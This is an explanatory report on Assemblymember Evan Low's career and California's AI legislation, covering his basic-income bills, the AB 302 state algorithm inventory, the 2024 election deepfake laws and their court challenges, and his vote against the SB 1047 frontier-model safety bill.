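# Evan Low and the regulation of artificial intelligence in California

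## Evan Low's career and how California passes technology laws

Evan Low, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, served in the California State Assembly, the lower house of the state Legislature, from December 2014 to December 2024. By the end of his tenure, the Legislature was handling dozens of bills on artificial intelligence. Low wrote a few of them and voted on many more. He had also co-founded the Legislature's technology caucus, but he did not chair the committee that most of the AI bills had to get through. His influence over them depended on which posts he held and when, and on a procedure that allows a bill to fail without anyone voting against it.

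### Offices and committee posts

Low began his political career in Campbell, a small city next to San José. He ran unsuccessfully for city council in 2004 and won a seat in 2006, becoming the first Asian American elected to the council, according to the LGBTQ+ Victory Fund, the campaign organization he has led since March 2025. Campbell's five council members choose the mayor from among themselves, and they chose Low in December 2009 and again for 2013.

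He won his Assembly seat in November 2014. His first district, the 28th, included Campbell, Cupertino, Los Gatos, Saratoga and part of San José. After redistricting, he ran in the new 26th, which covers Cupertino, Sunnyvale and Santa Clara, and represented it from 2022. He could have stayed until 2026 under term limits, as the Bay Area Reporter noted, but he gave up the seat in 2024 to run for Congress and lost.

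The Speaker, who leads the Assembly, assigns its members to committees. When Anthony Rendon became Speaker in March 2016, *Ch-Ch-Changes* (2016), a bulletin from the California State Association of Counties (CSAC), listed Low as assistant majority whip, a junior leadership post. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2017) shows that by January 2017 he chaired the Elections and Redistricting Committee and sat on four others, including Business and Professions.

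Low's most important post was chair of the Business and Professions Committee. Rendon appointed him in April 2017 and gave Elections to Marc Berman of Palo Alto, according to the Office of Speaker Anthony Rendon's *Speaker Rendon Announces Assembly Committee Changes* (2017). Some biographies date Low's chairmanship from March 2016, which is a year too early. The CSAC list for that month lists Rudy Salas, a Democrat from Bakersfield, as chair. Salas lost the post after he became the only Assembly Democrat to vote against a major transportation deal, the local television station KERO reported in *Assemblyman Rudy Salas removed from Business and Professions Committee*.

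Business and Professions oversees the state's medical board, the nursing profession and other licensed occupations. People in Sacramento call it a "juice" committee. According to Word & Brown's *Speaker Rendon Names New California Assembly Committee Chairs* (2016), juice committees handle bills that affect lucrative or politically connected industries, so a seat on one, and especially the chair, tends to bring in campaign contributions. The post gave Low a say over who may practise a trade in California and on what terms, but no special authority over software or data.

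### The 2021 removal

On November 17, 2021, Rendon wrote to the Assembly's chief clerk that Berman would replace Low as chair. In the letter, printed in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2021), Rendon also removed Low from the committee and gave no reason. Low had been chair for about four and a half years, which press reports rounded up to five.

The reaction was angry and mostly about representation. Low is openly gay and chaired the Legislature's LGBTQ caucus at the time. The Bay Area Reporter wrote that Rendon had outraged LGBTQ and Asian Pacific Islander leaders by replacing a gay Asian chair with a straight white colleague. San José Spotlight reported that BAYMEC, a Bay Area political action committee that backs LGBTQ candidates, said it was "shocked and outraged" and pressed Rendon for his reasons. The director of Equality California, a statewide advocacy group, said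 he was "deeply concerned."

The only explanations came from people who would not give their names. Someone within the Legislature described the removal as an act of revenge, according to ABC10's *Asm. Evan Low removed as chair of a committee 'without explanation'*. AsAmNews' *Gay Asian Lawmaker Kicked Off Committee* (2021) cited a source close to Low who spoke of a growing rift between Rendon, Low and other Democrats. INTO, an LGBTQ news site, reported that other leaders had quietly urged Low to seek the speakership himself and that he had declined. Low's office said only that serving on the committee had been an honor.

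This evidence is thin, and at least one of the sources had an interest in how the story came out. The Salas case shows that Rendon would take this same chair away from a member who crossed him, but Salas had cast a public vote, and Low had not obviously done anything similar. The reported motives, a personal rift and a leadership challenge that never happened, do not involve any technology bill. Low later returned to the committee as an ordinary member. FastDemocracy's *Evan Low*, a legislative tracking page from his final term, lists him there and on the Rules Committee, and as chair of a select committee on workforce development and diversity in the "innovation economy." Select committees study a subject and do not usually decide whether bills advance.

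### Andrew Yang, automation and jobs

Low was optimistic in his earliest recorded comments on how machines affect work. In *Evan Low Looks At Government Through A Millennial Lens*, a CALinnovates podcast interview from a few weeks before the November 2016 election, he told the host, whose group speaks for technology businesses, that where jobs disappear "the innovation economy can often times fill that void." At the time he worried mostly about government, which he thought was slow and poorly informed. He recalled that when he lobbied a senator on a ride-hailing bill, the senator asked him what Uber was.

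On January 15, 2020, Low became national co-chair of Andrew Yang's campaign for the Democratic presidential nomination. He had earlier endorsed Kamala Harris, who dropped out in December 2019. Yang, a New York entrepreneur, campaigned on the claim that automation was destroying American jobs and proposed a universal basic income of $1,000 a month for every adult.

Low's endorsement statement, quoted in San José Spotlight's *Assemblyman Evan Low joins Andrew Yang's presidential campaign*, praises Yang's "innovative solutions" in general terms and does not mention automation. Speaking to San Jose Inside, Low cited "a lot of overlap" on issues facing younger people and his pride in seeing an Asian American on the debate stage. The newspaper, rather than Low, connected his technology caucus to Yang's concerns about the future of work.

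Low took up the subject himself a month later, after Yang had left the race, by introducing a bill called AB 2712. In his Assembly office's press release, *To Expand Economic Security in the Wake of Automation* (2020), he said Californians had to keep discussing "how the job loss that comes with automation will profoundly change our economy." The bill would have offered $1,000 a month to Californians over 18, with people on some existing benefits choosing between those and the new payment. A 10 percent tax on goods and services, with exceptions for medicines, clothing and groceries, would have funded it.

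Two critics criticized the idea in San José Spotlight's *Silicon Valley lawmaker wants to bring Andrew Yang's universal income plan to California*. Jeffrey Buchanan of Working Partnerships USA, a labor-aligned policy group, wanted the state to start with wages and bargaining power, especially in a region of trillion-dollar technology companies. He also objected that the bill excluded many people on public benefits. Lawrence Quill, a political theorist at San Jose State University, doubted that $1,000 would help much at Bay Area prices or that the state could sustain the program. He called basic income "a technological fix" for more complicated social problems.

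The pandemic closed the Legislature for two months in spring 2020, and lawmakers threw out an estimated three-quarters of the year's bills, according to Piedmont Exedra's *On the verge of becoming law* (2020). AB 2712 died in the Human Services Committee, as LegiScan's *CA AB2712* records. Low tried again in 2021 with AB 65, which passed the Revenue and Taxation Committee. He conceded that much work remained and said the important thing for now was "to simply begin the discussion."

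Only his third attempt, AB 3058 in 2024, named artificial intelligence. It would have set up a pilot program paying $1,000 a month for a year to people who had lost their jobs to automation or AI and had used up their unemployment insurance. Under the text on *AB 3058*, a page in CalMatters' database of the Legislature, applicants could identify themselves as displaced by AI, and the state employment department would decide whether they were. The text included no test for distinguishing jobs lost to software from jobs lost to poor business results, and making that distinction would have been the hard part of running the program.

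All three bills would have given people money, and none would have slowed automation or set rules for the companies selling it. But after the technology caucus held a briefing on AI with Stanford researchers, Microsoft and Google, Low posted that there had been "uniform agreement on the need for regulation" and for engagement on the future of work. He did not specify in the post what kind of regulation. The post is in the University of Pittsburgh's collection *Evan Low*, which covers February 2020 to May 2023.

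### Where AI bills go

In the Assembly, most AI bills go to the Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which also handles data privacy, internet platforms, facial recognition and drones. Ed Chau chaired it in January 2017. Jesse Gabriel chaired the 2023 hearings, and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan took over that November, according to the committee's *2023 Legislative Bill Summary*. She also chaired the 2024 hearings. Low does not appear on the committee's membership lists for 2017, 2023 or 2024.

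The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee received three AI bills in 2023 and 22 in 2024, according to its *2023-24 Legislative Bill Summary*. Three of the 22 were by Low, who had no vote in the committee. AB 2905, which requires automated phone calls to disclose AI-generated voices, became law. AB 3050, on watermarks and deepfakes, and AB 3058 died in the committee.

### How a bill becomes law

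The author of a California bill is the legislator who introduces it, negotiates its wording and asks colleagues to support it. A co-author adds a name in support and does much less of the work. Bill numbers start with AB if the bill began in the Assembly and SB if it began in the Senate. Low was the author of AB 65, for instance, and Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco was a co-author, according to the Office of Assemblymember Evan Low (2021). Wiener later wrote SB 1047, the 2024 AI safety bill that Low voted against.

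After a bill is introduced, the Rules Committee sends it to one or more policy committees, which specialize in a subject and judge the bill on its merits. A bill can stop before any legislator votes on it, as Low's AB 3058 did. Low introduced it in February 2024. It went to the Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee and then the Insurance Committee, and he amended it in March. On April 8, its first hearing was canceled at his request, and the bill went no further.

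Bills that would cost the state more than a trivial sum must also pass an appropriations committee, and many fail there. The committee places costly bills in the suspense file. Twice a year, legislative leaders decide in private which of them survive, then announce the results in a single hearing, usually with no debate or public vote. KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, counted more than 820 bills dealt with in one day across the two houses. Bauer-Kahan's first attempt to regulate automated decision tools, AB 331, died in the Assembly Appropriations Committee.

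The whole house then votes on the bill on the floor. An ordinary bill needs a majority of all seats, 41 of 80 in the Assembly or 21 of 40 in the Senate, however many members are present. Not voting therefore has the same effect on the outcome as voting "no." CalMatters (2024) found that many legislators abstain instead of voting "no" as a courtesy to colleagues who would resent a vote against their bills. Critics say this lets legislators escape accountability, since the record does not distinguish an abstention from an absence.

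In a later year's figures, published by LAist, the average Democratic legislator voted "no" fewer than nine times in about 2,200 opportunities and missed close to 100 votes on bills. Not voting is easier for a Democrat than opposing another Democrat's bill, but Low voted "no" on SB 1047.

Assembly members may change their votes after a bill has been decided, provided the outcome stays the same, so a tally reported on the night of a vote can differ from the official one even when both are accurate. KQED reported that Rick Chavez Zbur, a Los Angeles Democrat, voted "no" on AB 1990 and switched to not voting after it passed.

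A bill that passes one house goes through committees and a floor vote again in the other. Amendments there can be drastic. SB 721 proposed a state working group on AI when it left the Privacy Committee, but later amendments turned it into a bill about student housing. If the second house amends a bill, it returns to the first house, which must vote to accept the changes, a step called concurrence. According to the journal of the California State Assembly, Low, as chair of Business and Professions, reported five Assembly bills from the committee on September 10, 2021, with the recommendation that members agree to the Senate's amendments. Senate bills go to the Assembly second, so SB 1047 returned to the Senate after the Assembly vote.

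The governor makes the final decision on a bill unless two-thirds of each house vote to override a veto. A signed bill becomes a numbered chapter of that year's statutes. Gavin Newsom, governor since 2019, signed 41 of the 96 bills that had gone to the Privacy Committee in 2024, and he vetoed SB 1047.

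## State AI inventories and election deepfakes: the bills and Low's part in them

During Low's last term, the Legislature passed one law requiring the state to list the software that helps it make important decisions about people and three laws on AI-made fakes in election campaigns. Other legislators wrote all four, and Low voted for at least three. A federal judge has since struck down two of the four.

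### What AB 302 requires

LegiScan's *Bill Sponsors* lists Chris Ward, a Democrat, as AB 302's author and Senator Benjamin Allen as its joint author. Newsom signed the bill on October 13, 2023.

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 302* (2023) defines an automated decision system as a computational process, derived from machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI, that produces a simple output such as a score or a recommendation. The output must assist or replace a person's discretionary decision and materially affect people. The definition excludes spam filters, firewalls, calculators and plain databases. A system is high-risk if the decision it assists or replaces has "a legal or similarly significant effect" in housing, education, employment, credit, health care or criminal justice.

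California's Employment Development Department (EDD), which pays unemployment benefits, uses a Thomson Reuters program to look for fraud. The program uses data analytics to compare a claimant's details with outside data and rate the claim as high, medium or low risk. Staff use the rating when deciding whether to ask the claimant for more information, and the claimant can lose their income as a result of that decision. A person reviews every result, but this does not exempt the program from the law, which covers software that assists people as well as software that replaces them.

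The one difficulty is that unemployment benefits are not among the six areas. But the list follows the word "including," so a decision of similar weight should qualify too. EDD eventually took that view and declared the program under a category of its own in the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026). In the same report, however, the Department of Technology describes the six categories as leaving out other areas, such as tax systems, and an agency reading that could conclude that it had nothing to report.

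AB 302 required the Department of Technology to inventory, by September 1, 2024, every high-risk system that state agencies were using, developing, buying or proposing. Each entry must describe the decision, the intended benefits and the alternatives, along with any research on how well they work. It must also list the kinds of personal data the system uses and any measures against errors, bias and security breaches, such as audits or a way to contest a decision. The department must report to two legislative committees by January 1 each year until the requirement lapses in 2029.

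EDD's entry lists criminal records and the location of mobile devices among the data. It gives manual checks by staff as the alternative, and claimants who lose can appeal to an administrative law judge. The entry is weaker on evidence, since under research EDD explains why it adopted the software but cites no study, and its reviews for bias are internal.

AB 302 requires only disclosure. Agencies may use any system, with or without safeguards, and the law sets no penalty for omitting one from the inventory. It exempts the University of California, the courts and the Legislature, and it does not cover local governments. All 80 members of the Assembly, 62 Democrats and 18 Republicans, voted for the final version, according to LegiScan's *Roll Call*. Low therefore voted for it, but a unanimous vote is little evidence of any one member's views.

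### From no systems to six

For the first inventory, 198 of the 204 agencies asked replied, and none reported a high-risk system, according to the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025). The Secretary of State and two California State University campuses were among the six that did not reply.

CalMatters pointed to two obvious candidates. The prison system scored most inmates on their likelihood of reoffending with COMPAS, a program critics have accused of racial bias. Over the winter holidays in 2020, the Employment Development Department (EDD) paused benefits for 1.1 million people after Thomson Reuters software scored their claims for fraud. The state later confirmed that about 600,000 of those claims were legitimate. EDD would not tell CalMatters whether it still used the software, saying an answer could help criminals.

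Jonathan Porat, the state's chief technology officer, said that agencies interpreted the law themselves and that his department relied on what they reported. "We don't know how or if they're using it," he said. Deirdre Mulligan, who directs a law and technology center at UC Berkeley, was surprised by the result because the law specifically mentions scores and government uses so many. Samantha Gordon of TechEquity, an advocacy group, said most Californians would consider losing unemployment benefits at Christmas a real risk to their livelihood.

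Legislative staff had estimated that a separate bill by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, requiring the state to assess algorithms that make "consequential" decisions, would cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year. An anonymous source familiar with the estimates asked how that could be true if the state had no such algorithms. Porat suggested that agencies might have been thinking of future systems. That is possible, and the two bills did not use identical definitions, so the estimates are weak evidence of concealment. The omission of COMPAS is much harder to explain, since it was already in use and criminal justice is one of the six areas named in the law.

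The second inventory, published in June 2026, listed six systems in use. Three, including COMPAS, belong to the prison and parole system. California State University uses two, one to monitor students during remote exams and one to detect AI-written assignments. The sixth is EDD's fraud program. KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026) noted that the prison system had used COMPAS for at least a decade. At least part of the increase therefore came from better reporting.

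KPBS attributed the change to closer questioning of agencies by the California Department of Technology. But the meetings described in the department's report were with agencies that had already declared a system. Such meetings can remove entries that don't belong, and six agencies did withdraw seven systems, including a Department of Finance tool for analyzing bills. They are much less useful for finding systems that agencies failed to mention.

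Even so, the new entries contain information that matters to the people affected. One prison program scores people from 1 to 5 on their risk of a new felony arrest after release, using their age, gender and criminal history. A score of 5 excludes them from the state's community reentry programs. The prison system cannot change an automated score, so someone who disputes theirs must appeal to the county that supplied the criminal record.

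Some AI projects remain outside the inventory, including Poppy, a state assistant that drafts documents, and the university system's ChatGPT contract. These may not meet the definition, since drafting a memo is very different from scoring a person. Legislators have done little beyond requiring disclosure. SB 1248, which would have barred state employees from basing decisions solely on automated systems, died in the appropriations process in May 2026.

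### The election deepfake laws

An election deepfake is realistic audio, images or video, made or altered with software, that shows a candidate or election official doing or saying something they did not. California first restricted them in 2019 through AB 730. Its author was Marc Berman, who later replaced Low as chair of the Business and Professions Committee.

AB 730 prohibits distributing materially deceptive audio or images of a candidate with "actual malice" in the 60 days before an election. In American law, actual malice means knowing that something is false or recklessly ignoring whether it is. The distributor must also intend to injure the candidate's reputation or deceive voters. The ban does not cover material that carries a notice saying it has been manipulated, according to the summary of existing law in the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2839* (2024), which also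 refers to other exemptions. As of 2024, the law was due to expire in January 2027.

The Assembly first passed AB 730 by 76–0 in May 2019, according to LegiScan's *CA AB730*. That total does not show whether Low voted for it.

Newsom signed three more laws on September 17, 2024, seven weeks before the presidential election. He said it was critical that nobody use AI "to undermine the public's trust through disinformation" (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom signs bills to combat deepfake election content*, 2024).

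AB 2839, by Gail Pellerin, is much broader than the 2019 law. It covers deceptive content about election officials, ballots and voting machines as well as candidates, and it doubles the period to 120 days before an election. In some cases it also applies for 60 days afterward, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Elections* (2024). Distributors are liable only if they act knowingly and with malice, and anyone who receives the content can sue for damages. Candidates may post fakes of themselves, and anyone may post satire or parody, but only with a disclaimer that the content has been manipulated. Broadcasters can also rely on disclaimers. Because AB 2839 was an urgency measure, it took effect as soon as Newsom signed it.

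Low voted for AB 2839 in May 2024, when it passed 59–4, and again on August 30, when the Assembly accepted the Senate's amendments 63–8, according to the roll calls in FastDemocracy's *Elections*. The California Legislature's July 2024 text of the bill does not list him as a co-author.

AB 2655, by Berman, required large social media platforms, during set periods around an election, to block some deceptive election content, label other content as fake and give users a way to report it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Defending Democracy from Deepfake Deception Act of 2024* (2024). Digital Policy Alert's *Passed Defending Democracy from Deepfake Deception Act of 2024 (AB 2655)* explains that a large platform was one with more than a million users in California and that its duty to remove content began 120 days before the vote. Common Cause, a group that campaigns on elections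 and government reform, gave the example of a fake video of a mayor taking a bribe, posted on TikTok just before election day. The bill exempted parody and satire. Courts could order a platform to comply but could not award damages or impose criminal penalties.

Low also voted for this bill twice. The Assembly passed it 56–1 in May and approved the Senate's amendments 59–8 on August 28, according to FastDemocracy's *Defending Democracy from Deepfake Deception Act of 2024*.

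AB 2355, by Wendy Carrillo, is the mildest of the three. It requires political committees to disclose when an advertisement contains images, audio or video that AI has generated or substantially altered, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Political advertisements* (2024). This applies whether or not the content is deceptive. Minor edits do not count as substantial alteration, and breaking the rule is not a misdemeanor, according to AGORA's *California AB 2355 (2024), Section 8*. The law took effect in January 2025 as part of the Political Reform Act, which the Fair Political Practices Commission (FPPC) enforces.

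The Assembly passed AB 2355 by 64–0 on May 22, 2024, with 16 members absent, according to LegiScan's *CA AB2355*. The tally doesn't list names, but Low probably voted for the bill, since he voted on both of the other deepfake bills that day.

### The court cases

In July 2024, Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos under the name "Mr Reagan," posted a mock advertisement for Kamala Harris's presidential campaign. An AI imitation of her voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire." Kohls labeled the video as parody, but Newsom condemned it. Kohls's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute say in *Kohls v. Bonta* that he sued within minutes of Newsom signing AB 2655 and AB 2839. X Corp., the video platform Rumble and the satirical website The Babylon Bee also sued. None of these suits challenged AB 2355.

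John Mendez, a federal judge in Sacramento, temporarily blocked AB 2839 on October 2, 2024, about five weeks before the election, and struck it down permanently on August 29, 2025. His reasoning in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), decided in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, began with the First Amendment. When a law restricts speech because of its subject, the government usually has to satisfy strict scrutiny, which means showing that it has a compelling purpose and that no less restrictive method would achieve it.

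Mendez found that AB 2839 singled out speech about elections. It also favored one viewpoint, because it banned fakes that damaged a candidate but not fakes that flattered one, and it treated speakers differently, because candidates and broadcasters could use disclaimers where others faced a ban. He agreed that protecting elections was a compelling purpose, but found that the state had gone straight to censorship when it could have relied on fact-checking and on people answering false speech with their own. He also found the law too vague. Kohls's lawyers reported that the state could not tell Mendez whether Kohls's video broke it.

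The state replied that the law covered only material that could pass for a genuine recording, and that it allowed parody. It compared election deepfakes to defamation and fraud, neither of which the First Amendment protects. Mendez rejected the comparison because AB 2839 covered content that was merely "reasonably likely" to cause harm, including harm to a candidate's "electoral prospects," which is much broader than damage to a reputation. Unlike fraud, AB 2839 also did not require a victim who had relied on the lie and been harmed by it. He thought a compulsory disclaimer would "kill the joke" in a parody.

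Because Mendez accepted the state's purpose, his ruling leaves some room for a narrower law, but not much. The Washington Times (2025) quoted him as writing that the challenges of digital content "cannot be quashed through censorship or legislative fiat."

Mendez struck down AB 2655 on a different ground, ruling from the bench on August 5, 2025 that it violated Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act of 1996. Section 230 protects online services from liability for what their users post, and federal law overrides conflicting state law. Courthouse News reported that he did not need to decide whether AB 2655 also violated the First Amendment. His written judgment, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025), is based on Section 230 alone.

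The state appealed to the Ninth Circuit in September 2025 and filed its opening brief in January 2026. According to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, Kohls and the other challengers replied in March, defending the Section 230 ruling and arguing that AB 2655 also violated the First Amendment.

Pellerin and Berman wrote AB 502, which changes the state's rules on deceptive election media. Pellerin told a committee that it would keep legal protections in place "while these legal challenges are being worked out," according to a CalMatters transcript. An early version passed the Assembly 75–0 in April 2025. The final version had drawn 17 votes against it by August 2026, and Newsom signed it on September 19, 2026, according to GovBuddy's *AB 502*. Low had left the Assembly by then.

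### Low's own bills and other AI votes

Low's own deepfake bill, AB 3050, never got out of the Privacy Committee. In 2024 he also voted for several AI bills on subjects other than elections and was a co-author of two.

AB 2885 wrote one definition of AI into several existing state laws, including AB 302. The bill defines AI as an "engineered or machine-based system" that infers from its input how to generate outputs. Low voted for the bill both times it came to the Assembly floor, and it passed 71–0 and then 76–0, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence*.

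AB 1831, by Berman and the Republican Kate Sanchez, extended the state's laws on child sexual abuse material to images made or altered with AI. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1831* (2024) names Low as a co-author, and the roll call on FastDemocracy shows him voting yes, with no votes against. Snap and TechNet, a technology trade group, supported the bill alongside police departments, according to the California Senate's analysis. ACLU California Action opposed the bill unless it was amended.

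Low was also a co-author of Senator Bill Dodd's SB 896. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 896* (2024), state agencies that use generative AI to communicate with people about services or benefits must disclose that they are doing so and explain how to reach a human employee. The Office of Emergency Services must also study, "as appropriate," how generative AI could threaten critical infrastructure, including threats that could cause mass casualties. The bill set no requirements for the companies that build AI. Low voted for it on August 26, 2024, in a 76–0 vote, according to FastDemocracy's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Accountability Act*.

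His votes for AB 2655 are better evidence of his views on regulating the industry. That bill imposed duties directly on large technology companies, and one of them, X, sued to block it. Low cast his second vote for it on August 28, 2024, the same day he voted against SB 1047.

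## Low's vote against SB 1047 and the arguments on each side

SB 1047 would have regulated the development of AI models, unlike the deepfake bills that Low supported in 2024, which dealt with a particular use of AI. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to test them for the ability to cause a catastrophe and to take reasonable care to prevent one. Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024, and the Senate passed it 32–1 in May (Bustamante, 2024, *California Governor vetoes AI safety bill*). By August, much of the technology industry and several of California's Democrats in Congress opposed it.

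### What the bill required

SB 1047 identified frontier models, the most capable of their time, mainly by how much computing and money it took to train them. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined a "covered model" as one that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. A company could also create a covered model by fine-tuning an existing one (training it further on new data) if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency would have updated the computing thresholds every year, while the dollar figures would have changed only with inflation.

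The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms," which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. They also included harm on that scale from a model acting with little human supervision, if the same conduct by a person would have been a serious enough crime. Other similarly severe harms counted too. A harm did not count if the model had only supplied information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere.

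Before training began, a developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for critical harms, including those that might follow if someone modified the model, and when it would order a shutdown. The developer had to publish the protocol but could redact trade secrets and anything that endangered public safety. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. From 2026, it also had to hire an outside auditor every year. It had to report safety incidents, such as the theft of a model, to the attorney general within 72 hours.

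SB 1047 required developers to take reasonable care, not to guarantee that their models were safe. A court could judge a developer partly by comparing its safety protocol with those of its competitors.

The attorney general could sue over any violation and seek damages or a court order. The largest penalties applied only if a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. For a first violation, they could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and for later violations, 30 percent. If that computing power cost $100 million, the penalty for a first violation could reach $10 million. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) described developers as liable if models they controlled caused harm or an imminent threat. That is accurate for the largest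 penalties but omits the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred.

The bill would have barred developers from stopping or punishing employees who took safety concerns to the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner. This protection was broader than the rest of the bill, extending to contractors and unpaid advisers, and to warnings about models that cost too little to count as covered models. The bill also proposed CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups, if the Legislature funded it.

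Wiener had amended the bill substantially in mid-August, after advice from industry. He dropped the penalty for perjury and a proposed state regulator called the Frontier Model Division, as Bustamante notes. The bill kept a nine-member Board of Frontier Models with power to approve the agency's regulations. The AI company Anthropic had suggested several of the amendments and then gave the bill cautious support, saying its benefits "likely outweigh the costs," according to Ghaffary (2024), in *Landmark bill aimed at stopping AI from causing ‘severe harm’*.

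### The Assembly vote

The Assembly passed SB 1047 on August 28, 2024, by 48 votes to 16. Low was one of the 16 who voted against it, according to the California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024). The others were nine Republicans and six Democrats: Jasmeet Bains, Jacqui Irwin, Kevin McCarty, Cottie Petrie-Norris, Luz Rivas and Avelino Valencia.

Two other tallies have been reported. Ghaffary reported 41–9 within two hours of the vote. The bill needed 41 votes to pass, and *Vote Changes in the California Legislature* (Micheli, 2022) explains that members who miss a vote can add theirs later the same day. The early figure was therefore probably the count when the bill passed, with seven more members on each side adding their votes afterward.

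The 49–15 count in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, published by Senator Scott Wiener's office, is harder to explain. It adds up to the same 64 votes but puts one of them on the other side. If a member had switched, the journal should list the change, as it does for several other bills that day, but it lists none for SB 1047. The office may have made a mistake. It also gave the Senate's final vote as 29–9 in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, when the recorded tally was 30–9.

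Low could have opposed SB 1047 less openly by not voting. Thirteen members who had answered the roll call that morning, including seven Democrats, did not vote on the bill. Marc Berman of Palo Alto and Ash Kalra of San José voted for it, so representing Silicon Valley does not explain Low's vote. Chris Ward, Gail Pellerin and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who had all written AI bills, also voted for it.

Low is not known to have explained his vote publicly. He was running for the congressional seat of Anna Eshoo, who opposed the bill and was retiring, but that does not establish why he voted against it. Other opponents explained their reasons at length, but there is no known evidence that Low shared them.

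### The main opponents and supporters

Eshoo and Zoe Lofgren of San José, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, made the most detailed case against the bill. Lofgren set out her objections in an August 7 letter to Wiener (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). After the amendments, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote to Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas, welcoming the changes but still urging the Legislature to reject the bill.

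Some critics of SB 1047 argued that nobody yet knew how to test models reliably for catastrophic risks, so the bill would burden open research and small companies without clearly making anyone safer. They supported its whistleblower protections and CalCompute, though.

Industry groups were more concerned with investment. The National Venture Capital Association warned in its *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024) that the bill could "stifle innovation" and undermine American leadership in AI. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) made a similar prediction and complained of "unnecessary and arbitrary obstacles." OpenAI, Nancy Pelosi and San Francisco's mayor, London Breed, also opposed the bill.

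Wiener began his case by noting that the largest developers had already promised the White House, and later governments meeting in Seoul, that they would test their models for dangerous capabilities. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) argued that the public should not have to rely on commitments nobody could enforce. He had rejected stricter options, such as requiring developers to get a license before releasing a model.

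The advocacy groups Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice sponsored the bill. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited AI researchers, supported it. Hinton said AI needed "legislation with real teeth," according to Senator Scott Wiener's office. Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, announced his support for the bill the day before the Assembly vote, although he called the decision a "tough call."

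### Whether the risks justified a law

Lofgren told Wiener there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. She wrote that discrimination, misinformation and nonconsensual deepfakes were already hurting people and that the bill largely failed to address them.

Wiener replied that he was worried about new pathogens and about cyberattacks that could shut down the electric grid or the banks, and that he was not legislating against "Terminator" scenarios. OpenAI and Anthropic had both identified help with weapons as a potential threat from their own models. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, expected models to be able to create novel pathogens soon. Wiener also listed nine other bills that dealt with the harms Lofgren thought he was neglecting. They included AB 2655 and AB 2839, both of which Low voted for.

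Encode Justice replied in Gandhi's *Setting the Record Straight*, which cites a study in which researchers adapted GPT-4, then one of OpenAI's leading models, to perform rudimentary website hacks. Gandhi rejected the idea that society should wait for perfect information about a risk before reducing it.

Lofgren wanted evidence of harm, while Wiener and Gandhi offered evidence that models were gaining the ability to cause it. Lofgren's standard would be sensible for most products, but it works badly for a weapon that could kill thousands of people, because the evidence would come only when people died. However, the supporters' evidence in 2024 was mostly expert judgment and early testing, which could not show how near the danger was.

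Lofgren's point about testing was stronger. She wrote that the bill made companies follow federal guidance that did not yet exist. The final text required them only to "consider" such guidance, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology had published a detailed draft in July. Still, a company can test with reasonable care only if useful tests exist, and Lofgren and Eshoo were right that the field had few agreed standards. Wiener answered that waiting for complete clarity would mean never legislating. The reasonable care standard partly supported his answer, since it would have become more demanding as testing improved. Until then, companies would have had to guess what a court would expect of them.

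### Regulating models or their uses

Lofgren and Eshoo wanted federal rules on the physical tools needed to make biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. They also favored targeted laws against existing misuse, such as scams and nonconsensual pornography. AB 302 and the election deepfake laws similarly apply to how people use the software.

Wiener chose to regulate the largest models because he thought they had the most potential for both benefit and harm. He did not see this as a substitute for laws on particular uses. He explained that legislators in Sacramento usually take up such proposals one at a time and do not expect a single bill to solve a whole problem.

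Rules about use work when the user is an employer or a state agency that regulators can inspect. Someone secretly planning an attack won't file a disclosure, so the developer may be the only one able to prevent it. Controls on laboratory equipment would help against biological weapons, and may well help more than SB 1047 would have, but they wouldn't prevent a cyberattack.

### State or federal rules

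Lofgren and Eshoo had defended California's privacy and clean air laws when others in Congress wanted to override them, but they thought AI was different. They wrote that the United States could lose its lead over China if its innovation was damaged, and that the federal government would have to negotiate international rules. They also doubted that a state law could work, because if California restricted the release of a dangerous open model, a developer in another state could publish it and Californians could download it.

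Wiener answered that Congress had passed almost no major technology legislation for decades, apart from its ban on TikTok. Gandhi added that Congress could override a state law by passing its own. SB 1047 allowed for this by not applying where federal law preempted it. OpenAI also wanted federal rules. Wiener responded that the company had not criticized any specific provision of his bill, according to Longterm Wiki's *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047*.

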